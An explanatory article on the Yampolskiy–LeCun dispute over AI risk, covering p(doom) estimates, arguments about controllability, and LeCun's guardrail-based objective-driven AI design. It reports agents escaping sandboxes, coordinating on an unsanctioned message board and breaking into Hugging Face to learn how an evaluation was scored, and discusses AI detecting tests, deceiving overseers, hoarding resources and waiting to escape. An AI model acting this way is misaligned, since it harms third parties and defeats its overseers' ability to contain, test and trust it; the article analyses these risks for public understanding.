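# Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun's public dispute over AI risk

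## Who the two men are and what is known of their exchanges

Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who disagree in public about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Yampolskiy holds that nobody can keep control of a machine that outperforms people at everything, and that nobody should build one. LeCun expects such machines to arrive and people to stay in charge of them. Both have explained their views many times, mostly to other people. Almost the only record of what they said to each other is Yampolskiy's brief account in a June 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* reproduces.

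### The two men

Yampolskiy is a tenured associate professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Louisville in Kentucky and the founder and director of its Cyber Security Lab, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. His arguments draw on this security background. He told Fridman that an attacker needs to find only one hole, while the defender has an infinite surface to cover. In the early 2010s he proposed that engineers prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, though he later concluded that such proofs could make errors rarer but never rule them out. By 2024, when he was presenting his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he likened the control problem to perpetual motion, saying that people were asking for a "perpetual safety machine", which cannot exist. *Don't Build Gods*, a more recent episode of the podcast The Great Simplification,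 presents the same position, that "controllable superintelligence" is a misguided goal. Yet he told Fridman that he loves AI and favours systems that solve one particular problem, such as protein folding.

LeCun is a professor of computer science and data science at New York University. He received the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for developing convolutional neural networks, which power much of modern computer vision (Brown University, 2026). He also built FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. He directed it until 2018 and then became Meta's chief AI scientist, according to his written statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee (LeCun, 2023). He still held that post when Yampolskiy described their debates in 2024. He has since left Meta and founded the startup AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman.

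The new company fits LeCun's technical views. In Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he argues that the language models behind today's chatbots are a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence because they cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. But he wrote in late 2023 that there will be superhuman AI, and that such systems "will be under our control" and "will not dominate us nor kill us". These claims come from a numbered list preserved in a public archive of his posts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The two men therefore agree that superhuman AI is coming, or at least possible, but disagree about whether humans will control it.

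### The terms they use

Yampolskiy uses *superintelligence* to mean an AI system that outperforms all humans in all domains. He distinguishes it from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do whatever an average person can, and notes that people have begun to use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Fridman switches between the two terms, which makes some of the forecasts below harder to compare. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

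*Controllability* is people's ability to keep an AI system doing what they want, and to correct or stop it, for as long as it runs. Yampolskiy's case depends heavily on how long that control must last. He grants that developers may manage the next few models well but denies that they can do so indefinitely.

A *large language model* is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to be useful. LeCun proposes an alternative called *objective-driven AI*, in which a system chooses actions by predicting their results and minimising a stated cost. The system makes these predictions with a *world model*. A *guardrail*, in this design, is a built-in cost or constraint that every plan must satisfy, whatever the task. LeCun wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", a phrase from a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI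 not AGI?*. He contrasts this with the fine-tuning that language models receive. The two men also disagree about the release of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In that dispute, these models are usually called "open source".

### What survives of the exchanges

About half an hour into the 2024 interview, Fridman brought up LeCun, saying that Yampolskiy had had "a few exchanges" with him. He read out one of LeCun's posts and asked Yampolskiy to argue first for it and then against it. Yampolskiy declined to argue for it. "I cannot make a case that he's right," he answered, adding that LeCun was wrong in so many ways that he had trouble remembering them all. He was still friendly about LeCun, calling him "a Facebook buddy" and saying he had "a lot of fun having those little debates with him". He then disputed LeCun's claim that people control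 AI because they design it and, when Fridman prompted him, LeCun's defence of open release.

This is the strongest evidence that the two ever argued directly, but it is weak. Yampolskiy gave no date for any debate and was relying on memory ("I'm trying to remember their arguments"). Fridman's arguments can't be treated as LeCun's either. He guessed at LeCun's opinion at one point, saying "I think", and later said that many of his own disagreements were devil's advocacy.

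LeCun had not written the post to Yampolskiy either. In the Hugging Face archive, it appears beside a message by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, who had praised safety work on open models but wished that LeCun would do more to acknowledge risks. LeCun's post begins "I do acknowledge risks", which seems to answer Critch. The archive has no dates, but a neighbouring post from a computer vision conference in Paris suggests that LeCun wrote his in early October 2023, about eight months before the interview.

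No Facebook or X thread of the debates themselves has been found so far, nor has any reply by LeCun that names Yampolskiy or any later interview in which either man discusses the other. Such records may well exist, since old comment threads are hard to search. The last direct exchange that anyone can document is undated but took place before June 2024.

LeCun's arguments with other people are better documented. VentureBeat reported on one with Yoshua Bengio, a fellow pioneer of neural networks, which began with a post on LeCun's Facebook page and drew more than 150 comments. Another survives as a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a machine with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. LeCun did argue about AI risk on Facebook, then, which makes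 Yampolskiy's description believable. Because there is less record of the two men's own exchanges, LeCun's answers to Yampolskiy's particular points mostly have to come from what he told others.

### How far apart they are in numbers

Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as putting the probability that AGI will kill all humans at "99.99 and many more nines percent", and said that engineers who build the leading systems tend to put it between 1 and 20%. When Fridman asked him directly for his estimate, Yampolskiy asked over what time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy then argued that the number must be high, saying the question is whether people will create the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs, and whether it will then have zero bugs for a century or more.

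Later in the interview he imagined a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each carried an independent probability ε of a fatal error, the chance of surviving all N of them would be (1 − ε)ᴺ, and even odds of survival would require ε to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The formula is an illustration and not Yampolskiy's own, but it suggests where the nines could come from.

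It also shows that they would depend on errors being independent and on any single error being able to kill everybody. Fridman challenged the second assumption, saying that an unintended action is a long way from the destruction of civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that damage is proportionate to capability, so a system able to affect all of humanity could fail on that scale. This explains how bad a failure could be, but gives no reason to think that the first serious failure would be of the worst kind.

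Published figures for Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity vary. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which dates from LeCun's time at Meta, gives 99.999999%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, gives 99.99%. The first figure leaves humanity one chance in a hundred million, and the second leaves one in ten thousand. Neither article offers a calculation that would favour one figure over the other, and the extra nines are probably better read as emphasis than as measurement.

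TechRadar puts LeCun's probability of doom at under 0.01%, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article doesn't quote him or say when he gave the figure, so there is no good evidence that he chose it himself. The asteroid comparison has no definite value either, because it doesn't specify a time period. Axios reports LeCun as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is compatible with 0.01% and also with a considerably higher number, depending on how likely he thinks nuclear war is. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, likewise told CNN that such figures are gut feelings.

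Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's 0.01% differ by a factor of about a hundred million in odds, but they may not be estimates of the same event. Yampolskiy's pessimism is conditional. He sees no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and he advises against creating them. Somebody who accepted all of his reasoning and expected governments to stop the project could report a low p(doom). LeCun's comparison, as Axios gives it, has no such condition.

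The time horizons do not match either. Fridman suggested the hundred years, and neither TechRadar nor Axios gives a period for either man. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he could "go with" a disagreement over whether his predictions would take decades or years to come true.

Definitions of doom vary. Fridman asked about the destruction of all human civilisation and TechRadar writes of wiping out humanity, while Axios notes that some people also count a loss of control over society. Yampolskiy's own list of bad outcomes includes one in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". It is unclear whether his 99.99% covers that case. The two men would be far apart on any definition, but readers cannot tell from the figures by how much.

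### How each explains the other camp's error

Both men have tried to explain why others disagree with them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted doubters by the cause of their doubt. Some have no training in the field, some are sceptics by profession, and some have not read the literature or know only its weaker arguments. Two further categories could apply to LeCun. One is "wrong experts", accomplished AI researchers who specialise in something other than safety. Yampolskiy wrote that a person who knows all about cement does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. His examples of these specialities include computer vision and neural networks, the fields in which LeCun made his name.

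The other category is conflict of interest. Yampolskiy argued that people whose salary, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development will find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe, and he cited the tobacco representatives who vouched for cigarettes as an example. Neither passage names LeCun, who was at Meta when the paper appeared. Yampolskiy introduced the list by calling self-described sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings".

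One weakness of the classification is that it relies on a disputed consensus. Yampolskiy defines denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and his evidence for that consensus is open letters with thousands of signatures and industry coalitions. LeCun claims the majority for his own side. In posts from autumn 2023, in another part of the Hugging Face archive, he urged a "heretofore silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up against extinction scenarios, and said that the vast majority of them shared his opinion of the debate. A survey would be better evidence of majority opinion than either the open letters or LeCun's appeal.

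Yampolskiy conceded that "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for doubts about future superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. The paper defines an "AI safety skeptic" as someone who accepts the risk but doubts that safe AI is possible, a definition that fits Yampolskiy himself.

LeCun's diagnoses are shorter and ruder. He dismissed talk of catastrophic risk as "fantasies fueled by popular science fiction culture", in a post that is also available on Hugging Face, and called AI doomers the "useful idiots" of the proprietary AI industry. He admitted giggling at someone else's post on the psychology of AI alarmists, which described Elon Musk as having a saviour complex and Bengio as a hopelessly naive idealist.

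LeCun's harshest words were for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on Threads that a doomer who keeps working on AGI is "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or else has a "huge superiority complex" and thinks ordinary people unfit to have such a tool, The Decoder reported. He added that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he again spoke of a superiority complex when criticizing the idea that only a few people can control AI, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

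None of these remarks mentions Yampolskiy, and the ones about Amodei would fit him badly. Amodei is accused of warning about a technology while building it, and of wanting it controlled by a few people. Yampolskiy argues against building superintelligence at all, and in a comment quoted by TechRadar he called it "equally bad, no matter who makes it come into existence". The charge of delusion could more easily apply to him, since it concerns how powerful and dangerous AI systems are, but it has to be settled by evidence about those systems. The same is true of Yampolskiy's categories. LeCun's salary from Meta may have given him a reason to play down the risk, but that would not make his arguments wrong.

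## Whether people control AI because they build it

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman read Yampolskiy an October 2023 post in which LeCun wrote that AI "is not something that just happens". He argued that because people build AI and "have agency in what it becomes", they control its risks, which they could not do if it were a natural phenomenon.

LeCun had made similar arguments for years. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that building robots that take over the world would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* reports a post addressed to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which LeCun wrote that calls to regulate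 AI research imply that the researchers are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. Futurism quotes what appears to be the same thread, in which he wrote that these researchers "have agency in building the Right Things".

These versions rely on an unstated assumption in LeCun's October post that the people who have agency are competent and careful, since agency is reassuring only if they are.

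### Models that developers grow

Yampolskiy disputed the first premise. He recalled LeCun arguing that "we are not gifted this intelligence from aliens" but design it ourselves. He told Fridman that this was true of expert systems and decision trees, older programs whose rules people wrote by hand. Today, he said, developers set up a model, give it data and computing power, and it grows like a plant. They test it only afterwards to find out what it can do. He said that understanding a model trained for six months, even at a basic level, might take two or three years, but he gave no example to support the figure.

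Yampolskiy also thinks testing has a built-in limit. A test can catch a system lying, but no test can rule out that it will lie later, since it may detect that people are testing it. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thinks to check for. He said, roughly, that you could talk to a savant for an hour and never learn that the person can multiply 20-digit numbers, because you wouldn't know to ask.

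Fridman doubted this. He argued that hidden abilities should be about as large as the visible ones, and that a system that helps people write emails will not be followed by one that destroys civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that he would let a training run go ahead if developers could register beforehand exactly what the next model would be able to do, and got all of it right. That condition is very demanding. A developer who could reliably forecast that a model would lack a few dangerous abilities would already know most of what matters for safety, even without predicting how well it writes poetry.

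LeCun concedes more about today's chatbots than his post suggests. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that people who call large language models uncontrollable are "right", and that his remedy is a different architecture. The dispute over the first premise is therefore mostly about future systems.

Developers have a good deal of choice even though a model is grown rather than designed. They choose whether to train one at all, what data to use, what behaviour to reward, which tools to connect and whether to release the result. These choices are enough to distinguish AI from a natural event such as an earthquake. Yampolskiy's advice that "the only way to win this game is not to play it" also assumes that people can decide not to play.

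But LeCun's conclusion depends on more than developers' freedom not to proceed. Those who proceed must know enough about a model to choose well and be able to withdraw it if they chose badly. Bengio questioned whether they know enough when he told LeCun that nobody yet understands how to design safe, powerful systems, as reported in VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Yampolskiy questions both requirements. He told Fridman that a young superintelligence might do nothing alarming for a decade while it gathered resources and made backups.

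Another difficulty is that LeCun's "we" is ambiguous. When discussing how to give machines human values, Yampolskiy pointed out that the word could mean a system's creator, its owner or all of humanity, and that these people want different things. Each company might fully control its own model while nobody controlled all of them together.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy had made a more general argument four years before the interview, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He asked how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He chose the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argued that nobody can have both complete safety and complete control of it.

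Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes a workout would do them good.

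The highway example shows why explicit control is dangerous, but Yampolskiy also offers a proof that it is impossible, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Suppose someone orders a machine to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. Either way, it is not under full explicit control.

The proof is valid but shows little, because it applies to any machine that takes orders, however simple, and to any soldier. Suppose a car responded to a self-contradictory order by pointing out the contradiction, kept driving, and braked when the passenger next said "stop". It would be controllable in the ordinary sense, since people could still correct it and stop it.

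Yampolskiy argues that delegated control fails for a different reason: the machine is in charge. He is responding to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, that an AI should carry out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy says that these improved people would not be us, and that the machine would serve them against present humanity. They might even come to believe that nobody should have children.

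Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because otherwise it would be little use. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor can want the same thing as her patient, the patient's recovery, and still be useful because she knows more medicine. Yampolskiy would have to show that greater intelligence changes a machine's aims as well as its knowledge, and the adviser argument doesn't show this.

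Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and Yampolskiy treats them as trade-offs. The more the car relies on its own idea of what the passenger needs, the less the passenger decides. Humanity, he writes, is "either protected or respected, but not both". He illustrates this with a graph, sketched rather than measured, in which control falls as capability rises. LeCun could accept nearly all of Yampolskiy's further concession that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

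### What the impossibility results prove

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible". The word can mean that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the first, and he supports his case with theorems from about a dozen fields.

Rice's theorem, from computer science, is probably the most relevant result. It shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Safety is such a property, so nobody can write a universal safety checker. Engineers may still be able to prove a particular program safe, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. Yampolskiy himself says a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully verifiable.

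Yampolskiy raises this objection himself and answers it in terms much like those of his later dispute with LeCun. He writes that safety researchers "correctly argue" that nobody has to deal with an arbitrary AI "as if gifted to us by aliens", because people can design one with the properties they want. He agrees that they are right "theoretically", but thinks the industry won't do it. He bases this on conference attendance. A leading machine learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, so about 1% of researchers work on safety. If each of them were ten times as productive as the others, they would contribute 1,000 units of work out of 10,900, which gives about a 9% chance that the first general AI is built with safety in mind from the start.

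This estimate is weak because workshop attendance is a poor measure of how a company designs its products, and because the calculation assumes that researchers' chances of building the first general AI are proportional to their output. More importantly, the 9% describes how people behave, and they could change it by hiring differently. In this passage Yampolskiy grants LeCun's point that builders could choose, and denies only that they will choose well.

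In control theory, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem concerns the best possible regulator, and people often need much less than that. Someone can keep a dog out of the kitchen by closing the door, without having a model of the dog. The theorem doesn't settle whether any barrier could hold a superintelligence.

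The "perpetual safety machine" from the Fridman interview is even further from a proof. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, which have survived every test. No such law keeps the chance of an AI failure above some minimum. The comparison still has some merit, because Yampolskiy means that no engineer has built a machine that never fails in a changing world with hostile people in it. But his argument rests on experience, and further experience could overturn it.

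### Learning from failure

LeCun told Fridman that there would be no "silver bullet" and no mathematical proof that a system is safe. He expects designers to add guardrails, find that some are wrong, and correct them. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everybody. LeCun was speaking three months before Yampolskiy's interview and did not mention him, so these remarks only suggest how he might answer Yampolskiy.

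LeCun's favourite comparison is the jet engine. Turbojets run at very high temperatures for up to 20 hours at a time, and two of them can carry an airliner halfway around the world. Engineers achieved this by refining the designs over decades, LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. Manufacturers have no separate turbojet safety group because a better engine is also a safer one. He expects AI to become safer in the same way because superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He thinks machines will reach the level of a cat or a parrot first, and people will improve the guardrails as the machines improve. If one system goes rogue, he thinks others can police it.

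LeCun still compares developing AI to building jets. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI development is the safer of the two, given suitable safety standards, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is a more favorable view of these models than his 2024 remark that they are not controllable, but both could be true, since a developer might stop a model from giving certain answers without controlling everything it does.

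Yampolskiy gave Fridman two replies to this way of thinking. The first is that there is no second chance. The victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and credit card, and engineers can examine the pieces of an engine that explodes on a test stand, but an extinction would leave nobody to correct the design. LeCun would presumably answer that many smaller failures will come first, and Yampolskiy agrees that they will. He has collected examples of AI accidents and says that their size has always matched the capability of the system.

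His second reply is that those smaller failures work like vaccines, making society slightly ill so that it can tolerate something worse. After an accident that kills 12 people, he said, others will point out that smoking kills more, and the work will continue. Fridman objected that people would react very differently to a machine that murdered somebody than to an accident caused by automation.

Both patterns have occurred before. Fridman put American road deaths at 30,000 to 40,000 a year and thought that most people would accept those deaths for the benefits of cars. Aviation, however, became safe, as LeCun's example of jet engines shows. The vaccine argument gives a reason to doubt that AI will automatically follow the pattern of aviation, but it can't show that AI will follow the pattern of cars.

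### How the risk adds up

The following arithmetic is illustrative and comes from neither man. Let pₜ be the chance of an irrecoverable failure in year t, assuming none has happened before. The chance of getting through n years without one is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

| Yearly chance of irrecoverable failure | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
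| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
| 8.8% every year | 0.01% | 0 |
| 8% at first, halving every year | 85% | 85% |
| 8% at first, then 4%, 2.7%, 2% (8% divided by the number of the year) | 66% | 0 |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every 20 years | 41% | 0 |

A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. Reaching the 99.99% that Axios attributes to Yampolskiy would take a constant risk of about 8.8% a year over the same period. If the risk instead starts at 8% and halves every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 85%. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can keep control indefinitely therefore holds if the annual risk stays constant, however small, but not if it shrinks fast enough.

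The risk can fall steadily but too slowly to prevent failure. In the fourth row, it falls towards zero, but the yearly figures still add up without limit, so failure is certain in the end. Failure can also be likely when the risk starts low. In the last row, the risk never exceeds about 3% a year during the century, but the chance of failure by the end of the century is still more than half.

The yearly risk depends on how often serious failures happen and how likely each one is to be irrecoverable. The repeated engineering LeCun describes should make serious failures less frequent, while Yampolskiy argues that each one becomes more likely to be irrecoverable as AI grows more capable. The dispute therefore depends on whether engineers can improve safety faster than growing capability makes failures worse. Neither man gave Fridman a measurement of either quantity.

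### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, giving the argument a real example. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the following month and found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

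LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about this and the other recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just made the same complaint, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world".

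If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, the incident supports his claim that people could have controlled these agents, but it weakens the inference that people do control them. He once objected that calls for regulation imply that AI researchers are incompetent or reckless, and he now describes several leading labs in much the same terms. In 2016 he thought that a disaster would take many stupid mistakes and terrible design. One horribly designed sandbox is far from a robot takeover, but it shows that a leading company can make such mistakes.

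His remark that the agents did what they were told is also less reassuring than he intends. An agent that breaks into another company's systems while pursuing its assigned task resembles the car in Yampolskiy's example of explicit control, which stops in the middle of the highway when told to stop. The agents also may not have done what they were told. According to METR, they were trying to find out how the test worked, which is not obviously the same as doing the test.

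Yampolskiy's likely reading of the incident has to be inferred from his earlier work. In *On Controllability of AI*, he groups restricted environments with off switches and tripwires as ways of limiting what a system can do, and says that such methods are temporary at best. The sandbox leak fits that view, but it could also have come from a badly built sandbox that any competent security team could have fixed, and the incident doesn't show which explanation is right.

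The early evidence on the vaccine argument is mixed. According to the Korean report, the American industry is still arguing over whether to slow development, after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised fears of losing control. People who had simply become used to the risk would not be having that argument. LeCun's calm looks more like what Yampolskiy predicted, but LeCun was equally calm before the accidents, so they can hardly have caused it.

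After the break-in, people could still investigate and repair what had gone wrong. LeCun expects progress to work this way, and Yampolskiy would expect the same from systems at this level. They disagree about systems that can do far more damage, and a failure by weaker ones provides little evidence about whether people would get another try. Yampolskiy also thinks that a superintelligence might behave well until it could escape. A long run of secure sandboxes therefore wouldn't settle the matter for him, and on his assumption good behaviour could never count as evidence against his view.

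## Whether objective-driven AI would be safe by design

LeCun wants to replace language models with objective-driven AI, an architecture he set out in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and developed in later talks. He calls it safe because the system acts only after searching for a plan that meets its guardrails, so the people who choose the guardrails also choose how it behaves.

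### How the system chooses a plan

The architecture has six modules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. A configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand. LeCun (2024) describes those five in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture. Perception estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states, and a short-term memory stores them with their scores. The actor keeps adjusting the sequence until it finds the one with the lowest cost. Control engineers already use this method, which they call model-predictive control.

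LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the objective is to minimize the distance to Paris, and a rough plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal of a more detailed level, where the system has to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level and to every predicted state.

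In symbols, the system solves this problem:

In LeCun's proposed objective-driven AI, the system estimates the current state of the world from what it observes, then uses a world model to predict how each action in a sequence would change that state. It chooses the sequence whose predicted final state has the lowest cost, considering only sequences that keep every guardrail measure within its limit at every predicted step.

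Here x is the data from the sensors, E is the perception module, and s₀ is E's estimate of the current state. aₜ is the action at step t, W is the world model, and sₜ is the state W predicts after that action. C is the task cost, which measures how far the final state sₙ is from the goal. Gᵢ measures one kind of harm, and gᵢ is the maximum the builders allow.

This version treats guardrails as hard limits. LeCun's slides show them as "immutable" extra terms in the quantity to minimise. That is weaker, because the system would minimise C plus each Gᵢ multiplied by a weight, so a large enough improvement on the task could outweigh some harm. LeCun also writes in the slides that the system "must satisfy" its objectives, so he may intend the stricter version.

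### The contrast with language models

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e were 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. He concludes that nobody can fix this "without a major redesign".

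Developers fine-tune their models to behave well, but LeCun thinks fine-tuning can never cover every case. In a 2026 conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said there is always a long tail of prompts outside the training set, on which a model that had seemed very smart produces nonsense (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). An objective-driven system would work out each answer afresh and check it against the guardrails, even in situations its builders never thought of.

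LeCun's formula has the same form as the one that could explain Yampolskiy's many nines, and both are weak because they assume that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. Language-model agents now complete most of the work in tasks that use more than 100,000 tokens, which would be hard to explain if they could not recover from errors.

Yampolskiy shares LeCun's low opinion of current safeguards. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people had probably got every language model to do something its developers didn't intend. LeCun sees such failures as a reason to build a different kind of machine, while Yampolskiy considers them a warning against building superintelligence at all.

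### When the prediction is wrong

A guardrail in LeCun's design can only check predicted harm. In a hypothetical example, the harm limit is 0.2, plan A has a task cost of 2 and a predicted harm of 0.1, and plan B has a task cost of 5 and a predicted harm of 0. Both plans pass, so the system picks A, which has the lower task cost. If A's true harm is 0.9, the guardrail has allowed a plan that exceeds the limit because the prediction was wrong.

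Replacing the limit with a weighted cost doesn't solve this. With a weight of 10 on harm, the system estimates a total cost of 3 for plan A and 5 for plan B, so it still picks A, whose true total is 11.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes the same kind of failure and adds that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 1,000 harmful plans each score better on the planner's objective than any safe plan, and that the world model has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly predicting that each is safe. The planner then has about a 63% chance of choosing a harmful plan. With 10,000 such plans, the chance is over 99.99%. A system that searches more widely therefore needs a more accurate world model to stay equally safe.

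In his Harvard slides, LeCun lists "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve, and proposes that a system could plan for the worst case instead of the average. Suppose the world model gives plan A a one-in-nine chance of causing a harm of 0.9 and otherwise predicts none. The average harm is 0.1, which passes, but the worst case of 0.9 does not, so a cautious planner would choose plan B. This works only if the world model includes the bad outcome among the possibilities.

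Caution also conflicts with LeCun's aim of having AI systems learn by experimenting. He told Manyika that when a system is uncertain what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys from a highchair. He was talking about scientific curiosity, and laboratory experiments can be harmless, but a safe planner has to avoid some of the actions that would teach it the most.

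LeCun's preferred world model, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), predicts a compact summary of the future and leaves out details it cannot predict, such as the exact pixels of a video. This makes prediction easier, but a guardrail can't react to a danger the summary omits. Wang and colleagues warn that such models may compress information about hazards or make it hard to audit.

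### Tests of predictive guardrails

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on language-model agents in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A world model, usually the agent's own language model, predicted the consequences of each proposed action. In one setting, the agent could use the prediction as advice. In another, a gate blocked any action with a bad predicted result and sent it back for revision. The table compares agents using the gate with agents given no predictions.

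| Agent | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks with confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer on digital tasks, which supports LeCun's preference for building checks into the decision. It helped only Gemini on simulated household tasks. It also increased the tokens used per task about sixfold in the digital tests and threefold in the household ones. Advice alone did less for safety on the digital tasks, and lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM.

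Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions of danger were much less accurate further into the future. This matters for LeCun's design because his system would have to plan that far ahead. Some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may have come from making the agent reconsider. That result is less relevant to his design, in which the planner minimises predicted cost directly, so its choices would always depend on the predictions.

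Engineers who use JEPA models are adding separate safety checks. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) converts a finished JEPA world model's predictions into physical movements and checks these against obstacles, with a margin for error. In the earlier example, adding a margin of 0.15 to each plan's predicted harm would rule out plan A and leave plan B. A margin of more than 0.2 would rule out both, and the system would do nothing. The margin has to cover the model's errors without making the system useless.

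*GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating spacecraft and reactor operations, likewise treats the JEPA model as "one carefully bounded component" and adds formal checks and a way to refuse when conditions are unfamiliar. These additions are compatible with LeCun's plan to improve guardrails over time, but they show that a world model and a cost function alone are not enough.

### Drives that nobody builds in

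LeCun is also confident because he thinks a machine won't try to dominate people or preserve itself unless someone gives it that drive. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes in *AI Risk Skepticism*, he wrote that evolution gave people their desire for resources and influence, and that there is "no reason to build these drives into our AI systems". He made fun of the idea that a robot told to fetch coffee would destroy everything in its path, arguing that its builders would have to be extremely talented to make it so effective and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards. In the Harvard slides, he adds that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, "even in humans".

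Yampolskiy lists this claim among the technical objections that his paper rebuts. He answers it in one sentence, saying that LeCun dismisses research indicating that such drives do appear for "game theoretic and economic reasons".

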